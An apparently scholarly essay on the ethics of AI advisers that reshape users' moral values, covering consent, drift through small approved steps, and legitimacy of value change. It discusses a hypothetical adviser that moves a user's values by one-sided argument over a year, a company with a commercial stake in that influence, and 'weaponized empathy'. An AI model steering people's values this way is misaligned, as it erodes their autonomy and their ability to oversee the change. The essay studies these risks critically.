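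This is a good answer to anyone who objects to influence as such. It is weaker against the worry about Karin, because it relies on consent and oversight, and her experience over the year casts doubt on both. Lang concedes that it could be hard to predict how an adviser fitted to one person will behave and affect that person, which leaves questions about how informed the person's consent can be. The person's oversight also weakens as the influence takes hold. By October, Karin could have justified the change with arguments she had learned from the adviser, and the adviser would then have accepted its own arguments as proof that she had changed for reasons.

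As with Dutch psychiatric directives, the judge should be someone who took no part in the earlier conversations, such as her brother or a separate adviser that had never discussed her father with her.

### 132 earlier occasions

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a reply to Lang, Queloz argues that an equal right to ask for reasons does not give the user and the adviser equal power. The adviser can always point out that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier. The adviser may still be wrong, but the user may find its perfect recall hard to resist.

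Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts this description and sees nothing wrong with it. He replies that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist, even if it could be mistaken. If thirty friends and relatives had produced the same evidence, or the user had found the same pattern in her own diary, she should take it seriously.

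However, 132 earlier occasions are mainly evidence of what she used to value. A woman who stopped believing in vegetarianism last week has the same long record as one who is only tempted to eat meat at dinner. The record would be more useful if it showed that she had disowned vegetarianism five times, always just before a meal, and had gone back to it each time. Thirty friends would also be better witnesses than one adviser, because they have seen her in different settings and can disagree with one another. One mistaken assumption by the adviser could affect all 132 entries.

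A more persuasive adviser also makes the outcome of the argument less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that one adviser gets users to admit to a lapse in 60 percent of real lapses and 10 percent of real changes. An admission then multiplies the odds of a lapse by six. If a more persuasive adviser gets it in 95 percent of real lapses and 90 percent of real changes, an admission raises the odds by only about 6 percent. Developers could test for this by randomly assigning the adviser to argue that a user has lapsed or that she has changed. If users mostly agreed with whichever claim they heard, co-reasoning would not be distinguishing lapses from real changes.

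Queloz is also concerned about who controls the adviser. He wants developers to put protection from domination first and the public to be able to contest the norms that advisers follow. Lang broadly agrees, with some reservations about democratic control. He adds that a properly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could then influence her only through the adviser's built-in theory of value change, which the developer could disclose. An adviser whose maker kept adjusting it to sell more subscriptions would not meet that condition.

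### Preferring the AI's portrait

Lang's proposal assumes that an adviser can describe a person's values well enough to argue with her about them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how people react to such a description. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with an AI companion called Day over several weeks, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also completed a standard questionnaire with 57 questions about 19 values. An AI then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

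In an interview, participants saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on an AI's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen chose their own chart and five chose the AI's. Some of the five had good reasons. One had misread questions that the AI had understood, and another said the AI's stronger answers suited her better because Korean respondents tend to pick the middle of the scale.

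People's choice of portrait shows which one they liked, but it is weak evidence of which was more accurate. The AI matched participants' own answers exactly 30 percent of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64 percent of the time. Random guessing would come within one point about 44 percent of the time if people used the whole scale evenly. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks.

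The part of the study after the blind choice bears more directly on co-reasoning. Participants could now read the AI's reasons for each answer. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, and the AI had given it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. He had just chosen his own chart over the AI's, but after reading its explanation he agreed with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias. He may have learned something about himself, but people seldom talk about what they take for granted. In January, Karin might have paid her father's rent every month without mentioning it to the adviser.

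Other mistakes were easier to spot, such as when the AI scored one man low on valuing wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. The researchers also warn that such a portrait could present a passing state, such as stress before an exam, as a lasting trait. An adviser that relied on that portrait would hold the student to values she never had. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, call for studies of at least a year to find out whether people's AI-assisted views of themselves settle or drift into an echo chamber.

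### An assistant that pulls towards the past

Even an accurate record of a person's values could slow her in changing them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models an assistant that learns its user's values and also pulls her towards the values it has stored. The paper simulates whole populations, but its central result requires only one user and no social influence.

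Suppose a man with an AI assistant lives in a country that gradually comes to expect fathers to share the care of babies. Let *E* be the values that best fit his conditions, *V* the values he holds, and *M* the assistant's record of *V*. His values change as he learns from his surroundings at rate *w* and as the assistant pulls him towards its record with strength *a*. The assistant updates that record at rate *r*.

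- Change in *V* = *a*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)
- Change in *M* = *r*(*V* − *M*)

Suppose *E* moves at a steady speed *v*. Eventually the man and the record both move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The second equation then becomes *v* = *r*(*V* − *M*), so the record trails the man by *v*/*r*. Putting this into the first equation gives *v* = −*av*/*r* + *w*(*E* − *V*), and rearranging gives his own lag:

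*E* − *V* = *v*(1 + *a*/*r*)/*w*

Tomašev and colleagues write the same distance as *v*(*a* + *r*)/(*rw*). Without an assistant, *a* is zero and the lag is *v*/*w*, the ordinary delay in learning. The assistant multiplies that delay by 1 + *a*/*r*, so a strong pull does most harm when the record is slow to update. With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, the lag without an assistant is 0.1. A pull of 0.2 has these effects:

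| Updating rate *r* | Lag behind conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 |
| 0 | Grows without limit |

Lang's two extremes correspond to the ends of this table. An assistant that drops anchor never updates its record of the man's values, and his values then change at only a third of the speed of his conditions. An assistant that chases the horizon updates its record to match his values at every step, and it hardly slows their change.

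He may not notice the delay. The distance between him and the assistant's record of him is *v*/*r*, however strongly the assistant pulls him. At an updating rate *r* of 0.05, that distance is 0.2, so the assistant seems to know him fairly well even though he is 0.5 behind his conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their model, people use an assistant more when its record matches them closely, and with the default settings he would use it about 82 percent of the time. If the assistant flattered him, he might not notice even the 0.2 gap between himself and its record.

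Sudden change causes similar trouble. In simulations of a thousand users, recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the updating rate was below 0.1.

### What the model cannot show

Updating quickly to match a person's changing values looks almost harmless in the formula because nobody in the model is weak-willed. The man's values never slip and recover, so an assistant loses nothing by copying them at once. For the lapsed vegetarian, a record that updates slowly could be useful because it would still reflect their earlier values after a meal with meat. Tomašev and colleagues recommend faster updating with some caution, since in practice it could make a system swing back and forth.

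The model also rests on the assumption that conditions are improving. If the man's country were gradually abandoning human rights, the same equations would give the same lag, and the lag would protect him. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this. The model can show that an assistant slows adaptation, but whether that is bad depends on a moral judgement the model doesn't supply.

Other assumptions limit how far the numbers apply. The pull and the learning rate are the same for every value, although a person may be stubborn about family and easily led about food. The pull also stays constant however little he uses the assistant. None of the rates comes from measurements of real users, so a lag of 0.5 only illustrates the formula. Change also does not usually continue at a steady pace. *PEARL* (2026), which tests a method for updating AI systems as users' preferences change, excludes endless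 steady drift as unrealistic because people tend to settle after a period of transition. In the formula, the lag disappears once conditions stop changing, provided the assistant updates its record at all.

This basic version does not cover Karin's adviser, because it pulled her towards an outlook she had never held, but the same arithmetic can be adapted. If her surroundings stay where they are and the adviser pulls her towards a fixed outlook of its own, she ends up *a*/(*a* + *w*) of the way there, which is two thirds with the figures above. An accurate record of her January values would at least let her see how far she had moved.

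Tomašev and colleagues also propose an assistant that pulls the user less strongly toward her recorded values when her values lag behind her conditions, and restores the pull once they catch up. In their simulation, this frees users from outdated values much faster after a shock, especially if the record also updates faster. But the assistant has to measure how far the user's values are from those that fit her conditions, and the researchers say a real system would need indirect signals of that distance. For a vegetarian at dinner, or a daughter deciding about the rent, no signal could indicate that distance unless someone had first decided which values she ought to have.

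## Can a standing permission cover changes nobody can describe in advance?

Karin could also have given her adviser standing permission to challenge her moral views, although neither she nor the company could have described the outlook she would hold in December. People often give open-ended permissions, such as when they give a builder their keys or let a hospital keep their blood for later research. Whether Karin's permission would have covered her whole year depends on what limits such permissions have.

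### The same act under another description

The scope of someone's consent is the range of acts it permits. Neil Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that people permit types of act, not one particular act in all its detail. For example, a woman can lend a friend her camera without knowing what he will photograph.

The same act can also be described in countless ways. A nurse who takes blood may be using a syringe made in Scotland. The patient doesn't know this, so he hasn't agreed to a Scottish syringe, yet he has permitted what the nurse does. Manson explains this in terms of the patient's rights. Puncturing his skin without permission would wrong him, so he must know that he is allowing it. He has no general right against Scottish goods, so the syringe's origin doesn't matter unless he objects to them.

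The same conversations can be described as "discussing ethics with Karin" and as "changing what Karin cares about." If she has no claim against a company changing her values through argument, the second description is like the Scottish syringe, and she didn't need to know about it. But if a company does need her permission for a year of one-sided argument, the second description is more like the needle, and her agreement to discuss ethics was not enough.

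Philosophers disagree about whether unspoken limits restrict what a person has consented to. Suppose the patient can't bear Scottish objects but doesn't say so, although he easily could. Some think the scope of his consent depends on what he has in mind, so the nurse wrongs him, though she is not to blame. Others treat consent like a promise, in which a condition the speaker keeps to himself does not count. Dougherty (2021), in a book also titled *The Scope of Consent*, argues that the scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret the consent.

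### "Help me become a better person"

These theories disagree about Karin's request. On the first view, if she was thinking only of being more patient with her father, she permitted nothing more. If unspoken limits don't count, her words were broad enough to allow arguments about strangers. On Dougherty's view, much depends on what the company knew about her. If she had told the adviser in the first week that people who neglect relatives to help strangers have something wrong with them, the company had good evidence that she wasn't asking to become that kind of person.

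The word "better" creates another problem. A shopkeeper asked for "five red apples" can check whether he has brought what the customer wanted, but whether Karin has become better depends on the standards used to judge her, and the adviser was changing hers. If the company may use her December standards, almost any change will fall within the permission. So her request limits the company only if the changes are judged by the standards she held when she made it.

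She could explicitly ask the adviser to question those standards too. That would permit the discussion without specifying how her standards might change. She could still limit the topics, the methods and the length of the arrangement, because she can describe these in January without knowing how the year will end.

A user who ticks a box to accept the terms of service gets even less of a description. She knows that she is letting the company run the service. If a clause on page nine says that conversations may influence her views, she has not knowingly permitted that influence unless she has read the clause, and a tick is poor evidence that she has.

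### Research that nobody has planned yet

Biobanks have a similar problem. They store blood, DNA and health data for decades, and when donors sign the consent form, nobody knows which studies will use their samples. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, note that researchers had not foreseen the value of sequencing the whole genome of every sample. Asking every donor about every study would be slow, and people who receive too many requests may start answering out of habit. Researchers have developed three alternatives.

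| Model | What the donor decides | Who checks later uses | How withdrawal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | Whether to allow future research within a stated range and under stated rules | An ethics committee or governance body | She stops future uses, and in some schemes leaves completely |
| Dynamic consent | Which uses to allow, through an online account | The donor, if she has chosen to be asked, while researchers judge which uses need a new request | She changes, pauses or ends her permissions online |
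| Meta-consent | How researchers should ask her about each kind of use | The donor, for the kinds she wants to decide case by case | She changes her settings, with regular reminders to review them |

Broad consent differs from blanket consent, which *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* (2025) defines as giving data without any restrictions. *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples* lists independent ethical review of any future research among the conditions of broad consent. Manson adds that a donor who gives broad consent has not agreed to the sale of her data or its use by the police or insurers. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* (2026) reports that critics think broad consent may still tell donors too little about future research and its risks.

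*Dynamic consent*, an article promoting that model, describes an interface where people can change their choices in real time and those choices stay attached to their samples. In practice, researchers still set some of the terms. The CHRIS study, which has followed people in South Tyrol since 2011, asks participants to accept research in fixed areas such as heart disease and cancer. According to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, the consent is broad about these aims but very specific about oversight, data sharing and participants' rights. Anyone who refuses a required item, such as giving blood, is given an explanation and cannot take part if they still refuse.

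Ploug and Holm tested their own proposal, meta-consent, with a phone app in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017). For each kind of data or research, users could choose to be asked every time, give broad consent, give blanket consent or refuse all use. Of 1,000 Danes invited, 221 completed it. For private commercial research, 62 percent wanted researchers to ask every time, compared with 30 percent for public research. Nearly nine in ten thought it important to offer such choices. Half finished the app in under four and a half minutes, and most found the choices easy to understand, but Ploug and Holm did not test whether users had understood them. The low response rate also makes it unclear what other Danes would choose.

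### What carries over from samples to values

Dynamic consent and meta-consent both depend on earlier participation not changing how a person judges later requests. If researchers use a donor's blood sample to study diabetes in March and ask to use it for dementia research in June, the March study has not altered what she cares about. Karin's conversations, however, would change how she judges the next request.

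Withdrawing consent also undoes less for Karin than for a biobank donor. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations Regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (revised 2016) describes the withdrawal of samples and data as applying to future use, and a biobank can usually also destroy a sample. Karin can delete her account and have the company erase its records, but neither step restores the outlook she had in January.

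The US rule on broad consent is narrower than the comparison suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), researchers can use broad consent in place of ordinary informed consent only to store, maintain and reuse identifiable information and specimens. They cannot use it to get general permission for future procedures on the donor's body. A conversation meant to alter someone's values is more like a new procedure than a new use of an old sample.

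Sheehan and colleagues defend broad consent by pointing out that people often let others choose for them, as when someone asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant. She needs to know how the friend chooses and what he is aiming at, but not which dish he will pick. By the same reasoning, Karin could let an adviser choose the topics if she knew which moral outlook guided it. But the adviser's choices could change what Karin values, whereas a friend's choice of dish doesn't usually change what someone will want to eat later.

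Sheehan and colleagues also ask who should have the authority to design the choices. Airline passengers can't vote on the destination once the plane has left the gate, because safety and efficiency require a fixed route, while customers in a sandwich shop can choose every filling because they are the authority on their own lunch. Sheehan and colleagues consider medical research closer to the airline case, since it needs expertise and exists to help future patients. None of these reasons gives a company authority over Karin's values. She wanted to improve herself, and she had not accepted the company as an expert on what she owed her father. The argument against giving research participants more control therefore supports giving Karin more control.

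The best parts to borrow are the CHRIS study's strict oversight rules and the separate settings in meta-consent. Karin could let the adviser argue freely about charities, require it to ask before discussing her family, and forbid it from discussing religion. She could choose these settings in January because they describe topics rather than outcomes. But the topics would not stay separate, since an argument about how much to give a charity soon becomes an argument about the rent. She could also loosen the settings later, after the adviser had made her more willing to.

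### Five approved steps

An obvious safeguard is to let the adviser change Karin only a little before it has to ask again. Suppose a ten-point scale measures how far she puts family before strangers, and she starts at 9. Each permission she gives covers a shift of at most one point. At every stage, she would accept an outlook up to three points below her current one but refuse anything lower.

| Request | Her position when she agrees | Her position after the step | Lowest position she would accept at that stage |
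|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

After five approved steps, Karin is at 4, although in January she would have refused anything below 6. She approved the fourth step, which took her past that limit, when she had already moved three points.

Smaller steps would not protect her. If she will accept a change of up to *t* from the values she holds at the time, she will approve every step of size *d* as long as *d* is no larger than *t*. She passes her original limit once the number of steps exceeds *t*/*d*. With half-point steps, this happens on the seventh request instead of the fourth, and each change is harder to notice.

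Each renewal may still be valid for its own step. People become nuns or soldiers in stages, and we accept their consent to the last stage even though they have changed since the first. If Karin had moved from 9 to 6 because she had nursed a stranger through an illness, her permission for the next point would not seem odd. Her renewals are suspect because the company asking for them helped make her willing to agree. We would be similarly suspicious of a bank that sent a customer letters that gradually made her less cautious about debt before it offered her each new loan.

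Karin's renewals are less suspect if she tested the adviser's arguments than if it flattered her. Either way, the company can't treat five small permissions as proof that she agreed in January to the total change.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a starker example. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses. He then gets the same offer for a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by 1 percent. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and a man with 99 percent of Gandhi's reluctance poses little danger.

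The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But after five pills he has only 95 percent of his original reluctance to kill, and he would not mind going down to 90. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5 percent more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

The essay's remedy is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point that people can treat as a special dividing line. Before the first pill, Gandhi swears to stop at five, or gives his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He has to do this at the start, because at 95 percent he would rather put the fence at 90.

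Readers side with the original Gandhi because they know murder is wrong. Suppose instead that each pill reduced a bigot's contempt for his neighbours by 1 percent. He might also plan to stop at five and then keep going, but few people would want a friend to hold him to his plan. Gandhi's case shows how someone can approve every step towards a result he would have refused at the start, but not whether he would have been right to refuse it. Gandhi also knows what each pill will do, whereas Karin did not know how an evening's conversation would affect her.

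If Gandhi foresees what his later selves will do, he can treat the first pill as a choice about the whole series. If the company disclosed to Karin where users like her usually end up, she could do the same and either refuse the first step or set a limit before taking it.

### What could stop the drift?

Karin could set a fixed limit, so that her permission ended once she reached 6. This would restrict her less than binding herself against change, because she could still change her mind by other means. The company just couldn't keep relying on what she had said in January.

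Karin would do better to tie the limit to an event than to a score. In another of Alexander's examples, a man playing a computer game resolves to stop at midnight. Midnight is a natural place to stop, but at 12:10 he can always argue for ten more minutes. Likewise, Karin would hardly notice moving from 7 to 6, but she would notice when she was about to cancel her father's rent. However, she would be choosing the limit before hearing the arguments, so it might interrupt a good change. That is tolerable if reaching the limit leads to a review and not to a permanent ban.

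The company could also show her what she wrote in January each time it asked for permission. On the fourth request, she would have to consider a move from 9 to 5, not just from 6 to 5. This would help someone who had drifted without noticing. It would do less for someone whose new values made the old statement embarrassing, or who could no longer see the appeal of her old values, like Bailey in front of the Rococo painting she once loved.

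A pause without the adviser would test how much the change depends on regular contact. If 90 percent of the adviser's influence remains each day, about 4 percent is left after thirty days. If 99 percent remains, about 74 percent is left. A month would remove most of an effect that fades quickly, but not one that fades slowly. A conviction that lasts the month could still be wrong, since prejudices can last for decades.

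An outside reviewer would be the nearest equivalent of a research ethics committee. With Karin's agreement, the reviewer could read some of her conversations and check whether the adviser had kept to the permitted topics, presented the other side and respected the outer limit. The reviewer could do this without deciding what Karin owes her father. But Karin would have to show private conversations to a stranger, and a reviewer who depended on the company for work might be reluctant to criticise it.

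These remedies work best together. When Karin reached her limit, the adviser would stop. She would spend a month without it, then read her January statement and the reviewer's findings before deciding whether to continue. The changed Karin would still make the decision, but she would be considering the whole change, with help from a reviewer who had not caused it.

### Letting the adviser guess

An adviser could spare its users these requests by predicting what they would allow, and some people may trust it to do so. In Yun and colleagues' study, an AI inferred people's values from weeks of casual chat, and 13 of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. They liked seeing themselves from the outside but objected when the AI missed cultural nuance.

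The AI also tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. An adviser with the same bias might assume that someone like Karin was more willing to give up an inherited duty than she was. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an AI uses the appearance of understanding someone to deceive or misdirect them.

Even if the adviser accurately predicts that Karin would allow a change to her values, it still needs her permission, just as a man who knows that his friend would lend him her car still has to ask before he takes it. If the adviser can also change what Karin would allow, it can make its predictions come true.

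### Giving up the power to refuse

Karin might want to give the adviser irrevocable permission to form her values as it thought best. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against such an arrangement. Mill thought society should generally leave people free to run their own lives, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery.

Mill argued that liberty does not require that a person be "free not to be free" by selling himself into slavery. Mill respects a person's choices partly because they are evidence of what that person finds desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who stays in a hard job he could leave gives fresh evidence of this every day, but a slave's staying is no evidence because he can't leave. A person who sells himself gives up all future use of his freedom in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting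 him choose.

He extended the point to contracts in general, doubting that any, except those about money, should leave people no freedom to withdraw. But he also thought that someone who encourages others to rely on him acquires obligations to them. Karin should therefore always be able to cancel her permission to the adviser, but her father may be owed some warning before the rent stops.

Lang compares his limit on AI advisers to Mill's. He argues that a person cannot coherently use personalisation to submit to a dictatorial AI assistant that disregards her identity, perspective and experience. An adviser cannot help her live by her own judgment if her view has no authority. Lang thinks this holds even if she believes that moral truths are objective and that the AI knows them better than she does.

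Even if this claim is true, someone who believes that an AI is morally wiser than she is could coherently decide to obey it, as some people obey a religious superior. She would be mistaken only if she called this personalised advice. Mill's argument applies better to her case, because it gives others a reason not to enforce her submission, even if it is coherent.

Neither argument rules out Karin's actual year, since she could cancel on any evening. A standing permission must be revocable to be acceptable at all. But Mill's reasoning shows that if the adviser has made Karin want to stay, her decision not to cancel is weak evidence that it suits her.

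### Rules on how an adviser may influence people

Some developers have published rules on influence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude prohibits the model from manipulating people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It also treats influence that the model would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis.

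These rules mainly restrict how an AI may influence people. Karin's adviser gave her arguments and no false information, so it might have complied with Anthropic's rule all year. OpenAI's rule would be harder to comply with if the adviser kept leaving out the case for family loyalty. But an adviser could treat both sides fairly in every conversation and still move her five points over a year, and a ban on manipulation would not require anyone to tell her about the change.

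Outsiders may also find it hard to check whether a developer follows its own rules. In his reply to Queloz, Lang concedes that it is hard to verify that a "personalised" adviser is not a Trojan horse for someone else's values.

Mill discussed a similar conflict of interest. He thought people should generally be free to advise others to do whatever those others are free to do, but he was less sure when the adviser profited from the advice. He would not have banned the sale of alcohol, since people have legitimate uses for it. But because sellers gain when their customers drink too much, he thought the state could restrict them and demand guarantees. A company that earns more the longer Karin subscribes has a comparable interest. One suitable guarantee would be an independent test of how far its users' values move over a year, which the company would publish where new subscribers will see it.

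## What besides consent makes a change of values legitimate?

A woman on a train tells the man beside her why she stopped eating octopus. He didn't ask, and he would have said no if she had asked to change his mind about animals. By the time they arrive, he has given up octopus and started to worry about pigs. She has wronged nobody. In another case, a student accepts an invitation to a free weekend of meditation. Two years later, she has given her savings to the group's leader and no longer speaks to her parents. She said yes at every stage, but few people would find the change acceptable.

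A value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever one thinks of the resulting values. Consent does not seem necessary for this, because the man's change seems legitimate although he never consented to it. It does not seem sufficient either, because the student kept agreeing and her change still does not seem legitimate.

A defender of consent can answer both examples. People need permission only for acts that would otherwise wrong someone, and giving the man an argument he was free to reject did not wrong him. The student agreed only to a weekend of meditation, and by the time the group asked her to give up her family, it had worn down her ability to refuse.

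These answers are good, but they rely on more than consent. The defender still has to explain why giving someone an argument needs no permission while isolating her from her family does, and how much other people can shape her agreement before it stops counting.

Pettigrew discusses the problem of shaped agreement in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He imagines a host who offers a guest an ornament. She sincerely wants the guest to have it, but she grew up in a family that punished her for wanting anything for herself, and she learned to prefer what other people wanted because it kept her safe. Pettigrew thinks the guest would do some wrong by taking the ornament, though less than if he had threatened her. Her consent is weaker because of how she acquired the preference behind it, even though nobody is coercing her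 now.

Other preferences can support full consent even though they began under unjust pressure. Holt never wanted children but has one to escape the penalties that a partner and society impose on the childless. While looking after the child, Holt comes to see pretend play, which once seemed dull, as a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective. The pressure forced Holt to pay attention to a child but left Holt free to decide how to interpret the experience. The host had much less of that freedom, because her family punished the preference itself.

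If Pettigrew is right, Karin's permission in June would have been only as good as the process that gave her the values she held then. A company could not make that process legitimate just by getting her permission afterwards.

### Three people who came to love jazz

Nora Ammann's 2023 series of LessWrong essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, proposes a test of the process by which a person's values change. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions. She illustrates it with three people who did not care for jazz and now love it.

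Daniel fell asleep at a jazz concert that a friend took him to. He suspected he was missing something, so he spent several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, until he loved the music as his friend did. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley had no particular opinion of jazz until a recommendation system began showing Finley videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

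Since all three end up loving jazz, any difference in legitimacy must come from how they got there. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose each step and could have given up at any time. He also had what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of a value he wanted to understand better. Elsa may have freely chosen her first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to direct what followed. Finley's case is in between. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app, but Finley hadn't asked for the videos, the company had commercial reasons for showing them, and such systems can encourage compulsive use.

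Ammann calls the account preliminary and says that self-determination alone does not settle every case. She plans to test it on parenting and education, which are hard cases for it. When parents teach a four-year-old to share, she does not direct the process, and they might not let her stop it. Adults cannot stop some changes halfway either. A new father cannot pause parenthood to review how it is changing him, but that does not make his growing love for his daughter illegitimate.

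Like Karin, a person can also have the power to stop a change without noticing that it is happening. An adviser that meets Ammann's test would therefore need to show users where they are heading and let them stop. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) holds that requirements for disclosure, reversibility and the chance to contest what a system does should grow with the system's power to influence preferences.

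### The harm of preventing change

Ammann argues that AI systems can also do wrong by blocking legitimate change. A society that stopped people from pursuing new interests would restrict their freedom even if it left their present values alone. She also argues, in the style of John Rawls, that people designing a society without knowing their place in it would want everyone to be free to develop new values, because any of them might need that freedom.

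Such blocking can be unintentional. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure replaces the richer value it stood for. A student who cares about learning begins to watch her grade average, pays less attention to whatever it leaves out, and eventually stops noticing that anything is missing. An AI assistant could have a similar effect. In Ammann's example, George asks his assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it suggests whatever best fits the values he already has, he may never discover the hobby that would have given him new ones.

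This counts against protecting Karin by building advisers that never disturb anyone's moral outlook. Such an adviser would have spared her that year, but it would also have failed a man who was beginning to doubt the prejudices he grew up with. Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a summary for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, therefore treats avoiding both kinds of harm as part of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act as people intend.

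### A right to discover who one will become

Ammann's test applies to a change that is under way. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, the Cambridge philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi asks when people may try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice in the first place. In his example, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie wonders whether to talk him out of it.

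Akhlaghi rejects three possible justifications for Charlie to step in: that parenthood would be bad for Adam, that stepping in would serve Adam's interests, and that having a child would lower Adam's expected utility. In Akhlaghi's view, Charlie cannot know the relevant facts in time. Even if Charlie has a child of his own, his experience of holding it may be nothing like Adam's. Charlie would also have to decide whether to serve the interests Adam has now or those he would have as a father.

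Akhlaghi concludes that Adam has a right to revelatory autonomy, a right to decide for himself whether to find out how his life will go and who he will become. Akhlaghi bases this right on the value of self-making. Adam cannot control how fatherhood will change him, but if he makes the choice himself, he can later see the person he has become as partly his own work.

Other considerations can outweigh the right. If a man wants to find out who he would become by going on a killing spree, others may stop him because he would kill people. People may also stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of his body just to learn what that is like. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core values, so it takes a better reason to interfere with going to university than with eating a first cheeseburger.

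More controversially, Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference. Even if Charlie gave Adam only good arguments, he could infringe Adam's right by offering them too early or too forcefully for Adam to think for himself, or by speaking as if he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam. But according to a summary by Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi was a research fellow, he accepts that some advice, such as factual information, is permissible when someone asks for it.

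### Do we need a new right?

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree with Akhlaghi that people interfere in such choices, including by persuasion, more often than they can justify. But they deny that he has discovered a new right. They argue that the proposed right would not hold for many transformative choices and would cover many others that are unlikely to transform anyone. The would-be killer illustrates the first problem, because he seems to have no right to find out who murder would make him, not even one that his victims' lives outweigh.

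They also argue that Akhlaghi's account relies on what nobody can know as much as its rivals do. His own example of self-mutilation shows why this objection is serious. He says that others may intervene to protect a friend from gratuitous harm. But if nobody can know whether a transformative experience will be good or bad for the person who has it, they can't be sure that self-mutilation would harm the friend. If they can know this, Charlie may sometimes know enough about parenthood to object to it for Adam's sake.

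Akhlaghi could reply that extreme cases are easier to judge than ordinary ones. This is plausible, but it makes his sharp barrier to knowledge a matter of degree. The objection weakens his practical advice less than it weakens the right. Charlie can tell Adam what nurseries cost and how his own first year went without predicting how Adam will feel.

A related worry is that even a good reason can spoil an action when someone else introduces it. Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026) argue that people express themselves through the reasons they act on, and that well-meaning interventions can change what an action can express. Suppose a man is about to visit his estranged mother because he misses her, and his sister tells him that their mother is rewriting her will. He may still go because he misses her, but neither he nor his mother can be as sure of that. An adviser that told Karin that supporting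 a parent was good for her own mental health could have spoiled her rent payments in the same way, without trying to stop them.

### A right to stay as one is

Akhlaghi's right protects people who want to try a transformative experience, but Karin needed protection from one. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) defends a matching right to refuse such experiences and affirm the person one has already become. One of his examples is Samuel, a seventeen-year-old with enough credits to skip his last year of school. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to start university early, even if it would make him happier.

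Silver also bases this right on self-authorship. A person's past decisions have helped to make her who she is, and she may stand by the result even if it is not admirable. But people can lose the right if their way of living violates the rights of others. Society may try to reform criminals, for example, and a bully cannot complain that others want him to change.

Whether others may push someone into a transformative experience therefore depends on what she is doing to other people as well as on the benefits of the change. Silver considers a version of *The Terminator* in which a man from the future tells Sarah Connor that she must have a child to save humanity. Silver thinks that she may be morally required to have the child, but that the man would still wrong her by demanding it.

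Silver applies this to moral theories that require people to give large sums to charity. Regularly giving that much could change a person's priorities, so these theories would demand more than her money. This is close to what happened to Karin, who now gives away a fifth of her income. But her adviser might answer that well-off people already benefit from harms done to the poor. If so, by their first conversation she had already lost her right to stay as she was. Silver admits that his argument may fail if this charge is true. The right would then protect Karin only if the adviser was wrong about ethics, so we would have to decide what she owed to strangers before we could decide whether the adviser had wronged her.

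It is also unclear what counts as a push. Silver means compulsion in a broad sense, like Akhlaghi's "interference". If that includes every argument, the woman on the train infringed the man's right by talking about octopuses. It seems better to say that the right restricts pressure that is hard to answer or escape. A tireless and persuasive adviser could exert such pressure over a year, unlike a stranger in one conversation.

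### What an AI should say about having a child

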